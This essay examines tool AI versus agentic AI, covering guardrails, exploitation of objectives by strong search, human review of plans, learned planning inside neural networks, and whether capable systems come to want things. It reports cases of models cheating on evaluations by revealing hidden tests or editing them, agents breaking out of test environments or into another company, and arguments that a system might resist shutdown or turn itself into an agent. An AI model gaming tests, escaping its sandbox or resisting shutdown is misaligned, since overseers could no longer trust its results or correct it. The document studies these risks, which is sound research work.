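Some commercial agents now resemble Drexler's services, while others look more like the general planner he hoped to make unnecessary. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by the range of tasks they support. A domain-specific agent has a fixed range of tasks and only the operations it needs for them. An airline's customer-service agent, for example, might be able to look up tickets and issue refunds, but not access the internet or run its own code. A general-purpose agent takes open-ended requests and has broad tools, such as a browser or a command line. Examples include Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code and the personal assistant OpenClaw.

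In both cases, a large language model usually decides what to do next. The model inside an airline agent may be able to write a computer virus, but it has no way to run one. Its limits come from the surrounding software, whereas Drexler expected efficient training to remove much of the unneeded ability as well.

Limits in the surrounding software have an advantage because ordinary code can enforce them every time. Hong and colleagues describe an airline agent that could cancel a flight the customer had already taken. The agent's instructions prohibited this, but the model sometimes failed to follow them. A programmer can put the same rule in the cancellation function, which then rejects every such request. Hong and colleagues call these checks symbolic guardrails. A second AI model that reviews the agent's actions can make violations rarer but cannot rule them out.

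Researchers examined the rules in three sets of tests for domain-specific agents and found that code could enforce 74% of them. Simple checks were enough for 95% of those, or about 70% of all the rules. When the rules appeared only in the instructions, agents broke enforceable ones in 20% to 78% of tasks. Enforcing rules in code eliminated a large class of these violations without reducing the share of tasks completed. It sometimes increased that share, and one likely reason is that a blocked agent learns that its action was wrong and can try another. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5, a better model, also cut the share of runs with violations on one set of tests from 52% to 20%, but that is still far too high for a company that issues refunds.

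The guarantee covers only what the check tests. Hong and colleagues mention a rule that refunds above $50 require approval. An agent could issue three refunds of $40 to the same customer, and each would pass. A better check would add up the refunds, but somebody has to think of it. Code could not enforce about a quarter of the rules. Even an agent that follows every rule can still give a customer bad advice.

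General-purpose agents are much harder to restrict in this way. "Cancel this booking" has a few possible effects, while "run this command" can do almost anything a computer can do. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. A guardrail therefore can't reliably sort all commands into harmful and harmless ones. It can block access to the network or to particular files, which guarantees that the agent can't reach them, but each restriction also prevents the agent from doing some tasks.

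A possible compromise, close to Drexler's coordinator, is a general-purpose agent that works only by calling domain-specific ones. Hong and colleagues note that an agent's tools can include other agents, and that developers now have standard formats for connecting them. The airline's agent would reject a request to cancel a completed flight, whichever program sent it, but its checks would cover only the airline's part of the plan. If a coordinator is allowed to read a company's calendar through one service and send email through another, it can leak the calendar even though each service follows its own rules. To prevent this, the company has to track information as it passes between services, and somebody has to decide in advance which combinations to forbid.

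## Harmful plans from a system that only gives advice

Suppose a hospital asks a planning system how to shorten the wait for surgery. The system might be a single network or a collection of services like Drexler's, but all it can do is print a plan. Its objective is to reduce the average number of days between joining the waiting list and having the operation, because the hospital records that figure. The hospital could lower the average by opening its operating theatres in the evenings, or by requiring another round of tests before patients join the list. With the extra tests, patients would wait at least as long as before, but most of the wait would come before they joined the list and so would not be counted.

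A strong search will tend to choose plans like the extra tests, according to the second premise of the case against tool AI, and the hospital's managers will not reliably notice, according to the third.

### Why stronger search finds more flaws

A plan exploits the objective if it scores well because of a flaw in the scoring. Suppose each plan the system generates has a 1% chance of doing so. Suppose also that the scores of ordinary plans follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the scores of exploiting plans follow the same distribution but with a mean of 3.

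A system that picks a plan at random picks one that exploits the flaw 1% of the time. If it generates ten plans and reports the one with the highest score, the chance rises to 9%. Usually none of the ten exploits the flaw, but one that does will probably score highest. With 1,000 plans, the chance rises to about 96%. About ten of them will exploit the flaw, and the best of those typically scores about 4.5, while the best of the roughly 990 ordinary plans scores about 3.2.

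The result depends on exploiting plans scoring higher than ordinary ones, as the table shows.

| Mean score of exploiting plans | Random plan | Best of 10 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (same as ordinary plans) | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 1% | 3% | 15% |
| 3 | 1% | 9% | 96% |

In the hospital example, plans that exploit the measure would probably score higher on average than ordinary ones. Surgeons can operate for only so many hours a week, which limits how much an ordinary plan can achieve, while changing when the clock starts could bring the recorded wait close to zero. A stronger search would therefore probably produce such plans more often, whereas it would make them rarer if they scored lower on average. This holds whether the system carries out the winning plan or only prints it.

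Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) developed a general theory of this problem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They call an objective "consequentialist" if it scores only the outcome, regardless of how it came about. The Google Maps AGI that Karnofsky sketched has such an objective, because it scores each action by its predicted outcome. The alternative is to score the actions themselves, as developers do when they train a system to imitate people.

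Marklund and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed consequentialist objective tends to cause a catastrophe. The designer could prevent this through the objective alone only by supplying an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe. In one of their examples, an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid would be unlikely to do much damage by making random changes, because even getting a change accepted takes skill.

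They also proved that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. This supports using moderately strong planners, although a designer would have to know the right limit. The theory assumes that the agent carries out its chosen policy, so it applies to an advisory system only to the extent that people follow the advice.

### Measuring what search exploits

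Researchers have measured a mild version of the effect in language models. Developers often train one model to score another's answers, using people's choices between pairs of answers as training data. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers to a question and the scorer picks one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the quality of the chosen answers, using a separate "gold" model in place of human judgement. As N increased, their quality first rose and then fell. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, this pattern is inevitable for a broad class of such methods.

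Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much selection a given amount of feedback can support. They had a gold model with 70 billion parameters compare up to 300,000 pairs of answers, and they trained much smaller scorers on the results. They then tested the scorers on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 candidate answers each. In their mathematical model, the improvement over an unselected answer is at most

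```
σ √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )
```

Here M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread in the quality of answers, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. K measures how far selection moves the output away from what the model would normally write. When the best of N answers is selected, K is close to log N − 1, so selecting from 8,192 answers gives a K of about 8.

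Searching harder can help while K is the smaller of the two terms. Once K exceeds the other term, only more feedback can raise the limit, and further search risks exploiting the scorer's mistakes. The experiments fitted the predicted pattern well, even when random noise reversed about a third of the comparisons. The benefit of more feedback grows very slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of M, so doubling the improvement available from a thousand comparisons would take roughly a trillion comparisons.

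The models in these experiments resemble an advisory system because they only wrote text. The experiments measured answers that were worse than they could have been, which is far less serious than a catastrophe.

Strong selection does not always lead to worse plans. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a theorem for scores that equal a plan's true value plus an error. If the error is independent of the true value, very large errors are sufficiently rare, and the true value has no upper limit, then stricter selection raises the expected true value without limit. The hospital's extra tests violate the independence condition, because the same rule that raises the plan's score makes patients worse off. Developers can also require an answer to satisfy several scorers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites evidence that this reduces exploitation but does not eliminate it.

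Models that can run code exploit flaws in the test environment as well as a scorer's preferences. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task prohibited. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained concealed code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

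| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks in the suite were designed to take 16 hours or more (The Decoder, *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*), so very long estimates are unstable even with the cheating attempts included. The wording of the instructions may also affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

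The estimate is still more than twenty times higher when cheating counts as success. A developer who relied on the automatic score alone would have rewarded the model for cheating. In August 2026, METR also reported that OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation scored them.

Both cases involved systems that could act without a person approving each step, and they show what a strong search will exploit under that condition. A person using an advisory system would have to read a recommendation to break into another company and then agree to it, so these cases don't show what would happen with one.

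### What reviewers can catch

People would reject that recommendation immediately, but many exploiting plans are less obvious. Suppose the system considers 1,000 plans, ten of which exploit the flaw, and the hospital's managers approve every ordinary plan but recognise and reject 90% of exploiting ones. If the system recommends a plan at random, an exploiting plan gets through about one time in a thousand. If it recommends the highest-scoring plan and the managers give up after one rejection, an exploiting plan gets through nearly 10% of the time. If they keep asking for the next best plan until they approve one, the figure rises to about a third, because around four exploiting plans typically score higher than the best ordinary one, and each gives the managers another chance to make a mistake.

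The calculation assumes that the managers learn nothing from a rejection. Karnofsky expected people to correct the program whenever its output looked dangerous and then rerun it. Managers who noticed one suspicious plan could start the clock at a patient's first referral, and every plan that relied on the old starting point would lose its advantage. Review can therefore work much better than the calculation suggests when people recognise the flaw. It gives little protection when they don't, and they may miss it because extra tests before surgery can look like good medicine.

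Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, thought Karnofsky had underestimated this difficulty. His *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) identified four parts of the Google Maps AGI that nobody had explained how to build. The program would have to understand what its user wants, predict the consequences of actions, find a good plan without checking every possible one, and explain the plan to the user.

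Karnofsky's sketch loops through all possible actions. Yudkowsky pointed out that even route planners don't examine every route, and that the shortcuts they use affect which route they return. General planning is harder. Researchers took about 30 years to find a method of solving any position of a Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves, even though anyone can check what a given sequence of moves does. A planner that could improve on human work of this kind would have to do original research and write its own programs. Its answers would depend partly on which plans its methods could most easily produce, so a user could not predict them even with a perfect understanding of the objective.

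Such answers would also be difficult to explain. The full explanation for a pawn move recommended by the chess computer Deep Blue would be a tree of billions of positions. Yudkowsky also imagined a system that printed a DNA sequence for a protein that was supposed to cure cancer. People could not work out that the protein would fold as the system predicted, but a laboratory could make and test it, so in this case they could check the result without following the reasoning.

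An obvious remedy is to require that people be able to understand the plan. Yudkowsky replied with an example from a commenter on LessWrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system tells him that he will certainly die soon, and he takes his own life in despair. The prediction has come true, the disease is gone and the treatment cost nothing. The system causes this harm without aiming at it, because its objective covers the accuracy of the report and the cost of the cure but not whether the patient survives.

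### How the system describes its plan

In the same year Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Tools versus agents* that summarising the plan for reviewers is nearly the whole problem, because the system needs a criterion for choosing between summaries. If the criterion is that people will later agree the summary was good, a plan to lobotomise everyone could be summarised as "cure all humans" and still meet it, because nobody would be able to object afterwards.

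People can't solve this by comparing several summaries and picking the best, because they don't know what each plan would really lead to. They could train the system on small problems whose outcomes they understand, but Armstrong thought this would not guarantee accurate summaries of plans that affect the whole future. He considered spot checks helpful but too weak to rely on.

In the comments on Yudkowsky's reply, Karnofsky kept his two steps but specified that one fixed procedure would print the plan and another would answer questions about its effects. Neither procedure would select its output to serve an objective.

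This would remove much of the danger Armstrong described. A search for the plan that would shorten the wait *if the hospital carried it out* does not reward persuasion, so a plan that sounds too bad for anyone to adopt can still rank first. Persuasion is rewarded when the search is for the text that would shorten the wait *if the managers read it*, and that search may favour a misleading description. Builders of an advisory system therefore have good reason to use the first kind of search, which keeps the managers' reactions out of the score.

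The separation does not fix the flawed objective. The system still ranks the extra tests first, and a fixed printing procedure may describe them accurately without mentioning that patients will be no better off. In Yudkowsky's example, one of two plans for rescuing his grandmother from a burning house destroys her music collection, and the system will mention the loss only if it treats music as important. The managers could ask what happens to patients before they join the waiting list, but they would have to think of the question. *Superintelligence 15* concludes that a preview helps most when the system has identified something that might bother people but is uncertain whether it would.

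Yudkowsky also doubted that a fixed procedure could translate an advanced system's calculations into language, because choosing words might itself require predicting what a reader will understand. Karnofsky replied that software developers had repeatedly managed something similar. Google Maps, for example, turns calculations that would mean nothing to a driver into a clear map. Yudkowsky thought Google Maps was too simple to be a useful comparison. He preferred the winning entry in a competition to recommend films to Netflix customers. It combined 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be much harder to explain. Karnofsky suspected that its developers had good ways of seeing why it recommended particular films, but he had not investigated.

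### Plans that put the planner in charge

Armstrong's essay also considered a search that does take people's reactions into account. A plan that begins with an obvious murder is useless to a system that can only give advice, because people would stop following it. The search would therefore favour plans that nobody wants to stop, at least until it is too late. A commenter pointed out that the need for people to accept the plans could also make them more reasonable. Which effect is stronger depends on how easily the system can find bad plans that look good, which depends in turn on how well the reviewers understand the subject.

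Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* (2014) added an argument that requires no deception. The best plan for reaching a goal makes the most effective use of the available resources, including the AI itself, which may be far more capable than anything else its owner has. For almost any goal, the best plan may therefore be to turn the tool into an agent that pursues the goal directly. This step need not be explicit in the plan, which might involve copying the software into another program or arranging for people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

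In the hospital, the system might recommend letting software reassign the operating theatres every morning as patients cancel and emergencies arrive. That could be excellent advice, since a fixed timetable can't respond to cancellations. Following it would also give the software control over who has surgery and when, and the managers might agree to this for good medical reasons.

One commenter objected that a tool told to do a task and then stop would stop as instructed. Armstrong answered that a system can print a plan that recommends building an agent and then stop. The instruction limits how long the planner runs but not what the plan contains. He acknowledged that he could establish his claim only for a toy setup, in which someone specifies both a tool and an agent and finds that the tool's best plan is to become the agent. He wrote that working out how far this extends to real systems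 was "a much longer project".

The argument is weaker for modest tasks. A route planner would gain nothing from becoming an agent because, unlike a general planner, it cannot represent a plan to do so. The owner of a general planner can prohibit plans that give the system control of other software, but a gradual increase in how often people follow its advice is much harder to define and prohibit.

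### Checks that come cheaply and effects that come late

A more general safeguard is to restrict the plans the system may consider. The hospital could limit the search to timetables for its existing staff and theatres. The system then couldn't recommend extra tests, because they aren't part of a timetable. It also couldn't recommend treating some patients without surgery, which might be the best plan. A restriction strong enough to exclude unexpected harmful plans will also exclude many unexpected good ones, which are the reason for wanting a versatile planner.

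The managers could instead keep the wide search and require steps they can check along the way. A plan might have to predict how many operations the hospital will perform each week and how long patients will wait from their first referral. The managers would try the plan in one department and stop if the results differed from the predictions. This would expose the extra tests quickly. The approach works only if the harm shows up in something people measure, and early enough to reverse the plan.

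Some critics of Armstrong thought he had assumed an unnecessarily opaque system. One commenter on *Tools versus agents* observed that many AI systems store their knowledge in a readable form, so people can trace how a plan came about. A constraint solver that schedules nurses' shifts is transparent in this way. An engineer can pause it and work out exactly what it will do next, so it can't hide a scheme of its own. But if nobody wrote a rule against 14 night shifts in a row, it may produce a rota that includes them, even though every step was correct. Programmers may also give up transparency for accuracy. Another commenter noted that even in spam filtering, programmers who want a few more percentage points tend to move to methods that are harder to interpret.

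A mathematical proof is much easier to check than a hospital plan. A third commenter suggested a "Math Oracle", which would try to prove or disprove a statement from a given set of axioms as fast as possible. Its operators would reset it after every problem. A small program can check each line of a formal proof, so people do not need to trust the system or understand how it found the proof. They only have to make sure that the statement means what they intended. Another participant replied that such a system would be of limited use until people gave it knowledge of the physical world, and that detailed knowledge of people could make it dangerous.

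A quick automatic check is safe only if passing it amounts to completing the task. Proof checking meets this condition, because proving a statement just means producing a valid proof. A program can pass software tests without doing its job, and GPT-5.6 Sol exploited that gap. Results such as Yudkowsky's protein fall in between, because a laboratory can test them at some expense, but side effects may take years to appear.

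Policies are the hardest case because their effects appear late and other things change in the meantime. If the hospital adopts the extra tests, its recorded wait falls within weeks, so the plan looks successful to the managers. The problem might show up months later, when patients arrive for surgery in worse health, but a hard winter or a shortage of nurses could explain that equally well. The hospital can at least run a trial in a few departments and count the days from first referral, whereas an equivalent trial of advice on pension reform would take decades.

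## Search that a neural network learns for itself

The hospital's planning system searched only for ways to shorten the wait for surgery. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom worried that a sophisticated enough search would also plan its own work. Software that must find a good solution within an hour can do better if it first decides which possibilities to explore, what data to collect and how to divide its computing time. Bostrom thought a system that planned this way might begin to resemble an agent. It might find that the most reliable route to a solution starts with obtaining more computers and getting rid of anyone who could interrupt the calculation.

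Chess programs have managed their own time for decades without doing anything like this. They spend longer on difficult positions, but they can only keep calculating or move. Bostrom's worry applies to a system that can include actions in the outside world in the plans for its own work, and whose world model covers the machine it runs on and the people who can switch it off. A general planner for businesses could well have such a model, since businesses use computers and employ people to operate them. If the planner can only print advice, a person would still have to buy any computers its plan called for.

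In *Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs*, the reading group's discussion of this part of the book, one participant proposed giving the system a fixed energy budget for each question, enforced by a circuit breaker, so that it would have too little energy to work out how to trick anyone. Another participant asked what would stop it from answering the easy questions, claiming to have run out of resources on the hard ones, and using the spare energy for something else. The first suggested that operators could inspect a random sample of the program's steps, which the program couldn't predict, but conceded that it was an open question whether people could still recognise deception in very complex calculations.

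A third participant thought that only opaque searches, such as those in neural networks, could produce an agent internally, but developers now build neural networks.

### Learned optimisation

Bostrom's worry starts from a search that somebody wrote, but a neural network can also learn to search during training. Hubinger and colleagues (2019) analysed this internal search in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call the learning algorithm, itself a kind of search, the base optimiser. The network it produces usually doesn't optimise anything. For example, training optimises an image classifier to make few errors, but the classifier itself only turns pixels into a label.

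Hubinger and colleagues use the term "mesa-optimiser" for a trained network that runs a search of its own. Training might favour such a network if the tasks are too varied to memorise.

A network that searches has to rank its candidates, and the objective it uses to do so may differ from the one its developers used in training. Suppose developers train a planner on records from hospitals where patients join the waiting list as soon as a doctor refers them, so the recorded wait is the same as the real wait. A network that searches for short recorded waits would get the same scores in training as one that searches for short real waits. The two would give different advice only at a hospital that can order more tests before a patient joins the list, which would shorten the recorded wait but not the real one. Hubinger and colleagues call the problem of making the internal objective match the training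 objective inner alignment.

Learned search also makes it harder to keep the managers' reactions out of the score. When developers train a network on people's ratings of its answers, they reward it for how people react, so a network that has learned to search may search for text that people will rate highly.

The 2019 paper described a possibility. Researchers have since looked inside trained networks to see whether it happens.

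### What counts as search

World models, look-ahead, search and goals are distinct, but evidence for one is often taken as evidence for another. A chess network has a world model if it can predict that a bishop's capture will remove a pawn and attack the king. It looks ahead if it uses information about later moves to choose the present one, even if it follows only one line of play. To search, it must compare alternative lines and keep the best. If it had a lasting goal, it would favour the same outcomes across tasks, whatever its users had asked for.

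A simulator has a world model but does not choose actions, and a chess engine searches millions of positions with an objective that covers only the game. The world-model theorem of Richens and colleagues concerns only predictions.

Good answers don't prove that a system searches. *Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs* gives the example of a program that is told someone's plan and describes the main consequences. Very few of the countless possible texts would be accurate descriptions, but the program might produce one through a single complicated transformation of the data, without searching through them. To find out whether a network searches, researchers have to change something inside it and see what happens to the output.

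### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) studies the network without the tree search. The network has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. In each layer, it keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the board's 64 squares, so researchers can alter what it has computed about one square and leave the rest alone.

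Their main method, activation patching, starts with a puzzle that has a single winning line. The researchers move or remove one piece so that the winning move no longer works, and run the network on both positions. Then they rerun it on the original position, but at one layer replace the numbers for one square with those from the altered position. If the winning move becomes much less likely, the network was using information stored at that square.

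The squares that mattered most included the one the player would move to after the opponent's reply. Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carried information from that square back to the destination of the first move. A simple classifier given only the network's internal numbers could predict the later move with 92% accuracy.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for moves further ahead in the same network. He found traces of the player's fourth move, which is the seventh in the sequence when both players' moves are counted. The classifier's accuracy was low at that distance but better than for a random network. Cruz also tested 609 puzzles with two promising lines. When he disturbed the squares that belonged to one line, the network often switched to the other, which is evidence that it compares alternatives, at least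 on a small scale.

The look-ahead varied a lot with the type of position. When the opponent's reply was to capture the piece that had just moved, disturbing a single component roughly halved the odds of the correct move, which would reduce a probability of 90% to about 81%. When the opponent replied on a different square, no single component had a strong effect. A general search procedure would presumably treat both cases alike, so the network may have learned several specialised tricks. However, Cruz found signs that it processes the third, fifth and seventh moves in similar ways.

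The puzzles also favour look-ahead. Researchers chose ones that Leela solves and weaker networks don't, because those are hard to solve by rules of thumb. We can't infer from the results how often the network looks ahead in an ordinary game.

### A planner that nobody wrote

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a warehouse and onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into the wrong corner can make the level unsolvable. Researchers had already trained a network to play the game by reinforcement learning, without giving it a model of the rules. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how that network plans.

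The network has 96 internal channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board. Many channels stand for a direction. A high number in a "right" channel means a box on that square will later be pushed right, so the researchers can read the planned route before the player moves.

The network builds routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, extending each segment one square at a time. If a segment runs into a wall, a negative value appears there and spreads back along the segment, erasing the last few steps so that another route can grow. Where two routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. The network therefore generates candidate routes and discards those that fail, although nobody programmed it to do so.

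To test whether these channels hold the plan, the researchers erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps but let the network recompute what it could from the current board.

| Channels erased | Fall in the share of levels solved |
|---|---|
| All 59 channels that hold routes | 57.6% |
| 37 of those 59, chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The researchers could also change the plan by editing the numbers for box movements, which made the player take a different action in about 86% of attempts. The network had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, and longer routes tended to fade before they were complete. When the researchers multiplied by 1.4 the weights that extend routes, the network solved a 40 by 40 level. That was one level, but it is hard to see how the change could have helped if the network had only memorised responses to familiar positions.

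This is close to what Hubinger and colleagues had in mind, though the setting was very favourable. The network is designed to repeat the same calculation at every square, several times per move, which suits growing a route across a board. Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the channels, but they found similar structures in four other networks they trained separately. The routes start from the targets marked on the board, and nothing in the study suggests that the network pursues anything outside the level.

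### Rhymes and short programs

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that Claude 3.5 Haiku can represent possible later words before it reaches them. They gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before it wrote any of the second line, internal features associated with "rabbit" and "habit" were active. The model normally ended the line with "like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, it ended with "a powerful habit" instead, and the words leading up to the rhyme also changed.

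*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a general test. A feature counts as a plan for a later token if it promotes that token in advance and if suppressing it early changes the next token, changes something in between, and makes the later token disappear. If suppressing the feature has an effect only immediately before the token appears, the model counts as improvising.

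The researchers applied the test to Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. Given the same line about the carrot, it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no feature passed. Features for the sound of the words and for the idea of compulsion seem to have combined at the last moment to produce "habit". Gemma did plan in some of the 60 short programming tasks they examined. One task asked for the number of balls in a triangular pyramid with n layers, and Gemma wrote the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. Before it opened the first bracket, a feature was already promoting the 2 in (n + 2). When the researchers suppressed this feature, Gemma wrote a recursive function that failed the task's tests. In other places it improvised, sometimes switching between planning and improvising from one token to the next.

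Nainani and colleagues also compared Gemma before and after it was trained to follow instructions. The earlier version did just as well on the tasks that the later one solved by improvising, but worse on those that involved planning. Instruction training therefore seems to have improved an existing ability to plan.

*Where's the Plan* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested rhyming in three families of models at more than ten sizes. Ma and Rui first trained classifiers to predict the coming rhyme from the model's internal numbers at the line break. In ordinary text, classifiers predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, but in couplets they did much better, especially with larger models. By this measure, many models seem to plan their rhymes.

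In a second experiment, Ma and Rui replaced the model's activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the completions switched to the new rhyme. In all the other models, including Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than twice as large, almost none did. Those models had information about the rhyme at the line break but didn't use it. They relied on the last word of the first line, which stayed available while they wrote. A language model can therefore rhyme well without storing a plan, even though the classifier result alone would have suggested that it had one.

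The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts, and the rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. The test used by Nainani and colleagues looks for plans to write a particular token, so it would miss a plan that the model represents as a general idea and could express in many ways. These studies also cover very short plans. Choosing a rhyme eight tokens ahead doesn't require predicting what a hospital will do with the text. Models that reason in writing can do longer planning in text that people can read, and researchers have much less evidence about how much of it these models also do internally.

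### Solutions that the network discards

A network may search and then not use the result. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) returned to the Leela network and checked which move it would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first partway through, but a worse move replaced it in the final output. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles that passed the same filters, so forgetting is not rare.

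They repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests and found that look-ahead was working normally in the forgotten puzzles. The network also estimates who will win, separately from choosing a move. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, this estimate was higher for the position after the correct move than after the move the network chose. Nearly half of the puzzles ended in checkmate.

In a general set of puzzles, 57% of the solutions that the network found and then discarded involved sacrificing a piece, compared with 26% of the solutions it kept. Giving up a piece is usually a mistake in chess, and the network's last layers increasingly favoured safe moves. When the researchers shifted the network's internal numbers away from this preference, it found the right move in 71.7% of the puzzles whose solutions it had discarded.

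This suggests that the network doesn't always act on the best plan it finds. It's more like a mixture of look-ahead and habits, in which the habits sometimes override the look-ahead. That is reassuring if the look-ahead has found something harmful, but it also means that a system may be capable of plans that never appear in its output during testing. A small change in training could change how often the habits override the look-ahead.

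### From search to wanting

None of these networks showed a goal that lasted beyond the task, and nobody would expect one in a network that plays Sokoban. The argument that more capable systems will have such goals rests mostly on what hard tasks require. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made this argument in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). People had remarked that language models didn't seem to want anything, and Soares replied that the models were also bad at long projects, which he considered more or less the same fact.

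Soares defined wanting by behaviour, so that a system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many different starting points and despite many obstacles. A blender doesn't want to blend apples, but we might start to say that it did if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. A chess engine wants checkmate in this sense, because it gets there however its opponent plays. A long real-world project runs into obstacles that nobody foresaw, and a system that drifts towards a new target at each one will not finish the project.

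His second claim, for which he admitted giving even less argument, was that a system's goals may differ from what its developers trained it for. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but people came to desire food, warmth and friends, and later invented birth control. A system that is very good at getting around obstacles, and whose goals differ slightly from its operators' goals, might treat their attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

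Yudkowsky and Soares developed the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They are less categorical in *How could a machine end up with its own priorities*, part of the book's online supplement. They accept that an AI without much persistence might cure Alzheimer's disease, if a simple drug turned out to be enough. They think this is less likely for cancer, and they expect that curing ageing would take a persistent, strategic system. They also cite a security exercise involving o1, a model that OpenAI had trained to solve problems in general, not to hack. The server that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, so o1 got out of its test environment and started the server in a way that revealed the answer.

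*Aren't AIs just tools*, another page of the supplement, points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes cheated on programming tasks. Anthropic reported that the model occasionally returned the values a test expected instead of writing a real solution, or changed the test. The o1 incident supports the claim about persistence, but o1 was pursuing the target its evaluators had set. The cheating is better evidence for the second claim, since passing the test was not what the users wanted. Neither case shows a goal that continued after the task.

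### Where the goal comes from

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on Soares's post that a system may be good at saying which action would produce the most X without wanting X. One test is to ask it for Y instead. If its advice about Y is equally good, the goal came from the question, and anyone can change the goal by asking a different question. Arguments about dangerous AI depend on people being unable to control what a system wants, and Christiano thought Soares had defined wanting too broadly to support their conclusion. He did expect more capable systems to be more likely to want things, but he connected this with training that rewards them across many situations, so that they come to want the reward or something that goes with it.

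In one version of this objection, a tool prints a complete plan and stops. Soares answered that the world is too unpredictable for such a plan. If a chess opponent has 30 possible replies each turn, a plan for the next ten turns has to cover about 590 trillion sequences of replies. In practice, the system must either recommend running another planner as events unfold or observe each new situation and name the next action, often without an explanation that people can follow. Soares thought that calling the second kind of system an oracle would only make people feel safer than they should.

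Other commenters saw no danger in asking again at each step. One imagined an AI working towards an objective six months away while a person rates its actions every hour. Training on those ratings rewards actions that look sensible to the person, so the AI might never learn to pursue the distant outcome for its own sake. The commenter accepted that such a system might perform worse than one trained directly on the final result, but thought it far from obvious that it would be much worse.

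A defender of Soares replied in the same discussion that a system which wants whatever its prompt tells it to want would be very safe but would still want things. On this reading, Soares was right about the correlation, and whether people can see and control what a system wants is a separate question. This is a fair reading of the title, but most of the danger depends on the answer to that separate question.

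In *What Does AI Want*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry also argues that people use the word "goal" for two different things. He says that evolved creatures have drives that persist in every situation, including a deep impulse to preserve themselves, while the goals of existing AI systems are narrow and depend on the context. A language model does nothing when nobody is using it. Drexler takes a similar view in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), arguing that our intuitions about intelligence come from earlier examples of it, all of which evolved. These are good reasons not to assume that a machine will fear death, but they give less assurance about how it will behave during a task. If a system has six months to finish a project and would fail if someone switched it off, it has a reason to avoid being switched off for those six months, even if it has no drives.

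A trained network might instead have no single goal of either kind, only a bundle of heuristics that usually work. The forgotten chess puzzles are consistent with this. Soares might not disagree, since he expected a trained system to want a tangle of things that had gone along with success in training. He thought such a tangle could still steer reliably towards particular outcomes, as it does in people. In Leela, the tangle often steered away from a winning move the network had already found. The chess results cannot show whether training on longer and harder tasks would remove such conflicts.

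A critical review of Soares's post accepted the link between long tasks and wanting but named three ways things could still go well. A system might want to be honest and helpful strongly enough to override its other wants. Its developers might shape its wants so that acting against the developers never looks attractive. Or people might choose not to build systems that complete long projects on their own and instead keep humans in the loop, which is again the proposal for tool AI.

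Several of the optimistic replies were conditional. The language-model agents of 2023 got their persistence mainly from the scaffold and the prompt, which people had written and could read. One commenter said this would no longer hold if most of an agent's ability came from heavy reinforcement learning. Developers have since used much more of this training, so the observation that the models of 2023 didn't want anything is weaker evidence about current ones.

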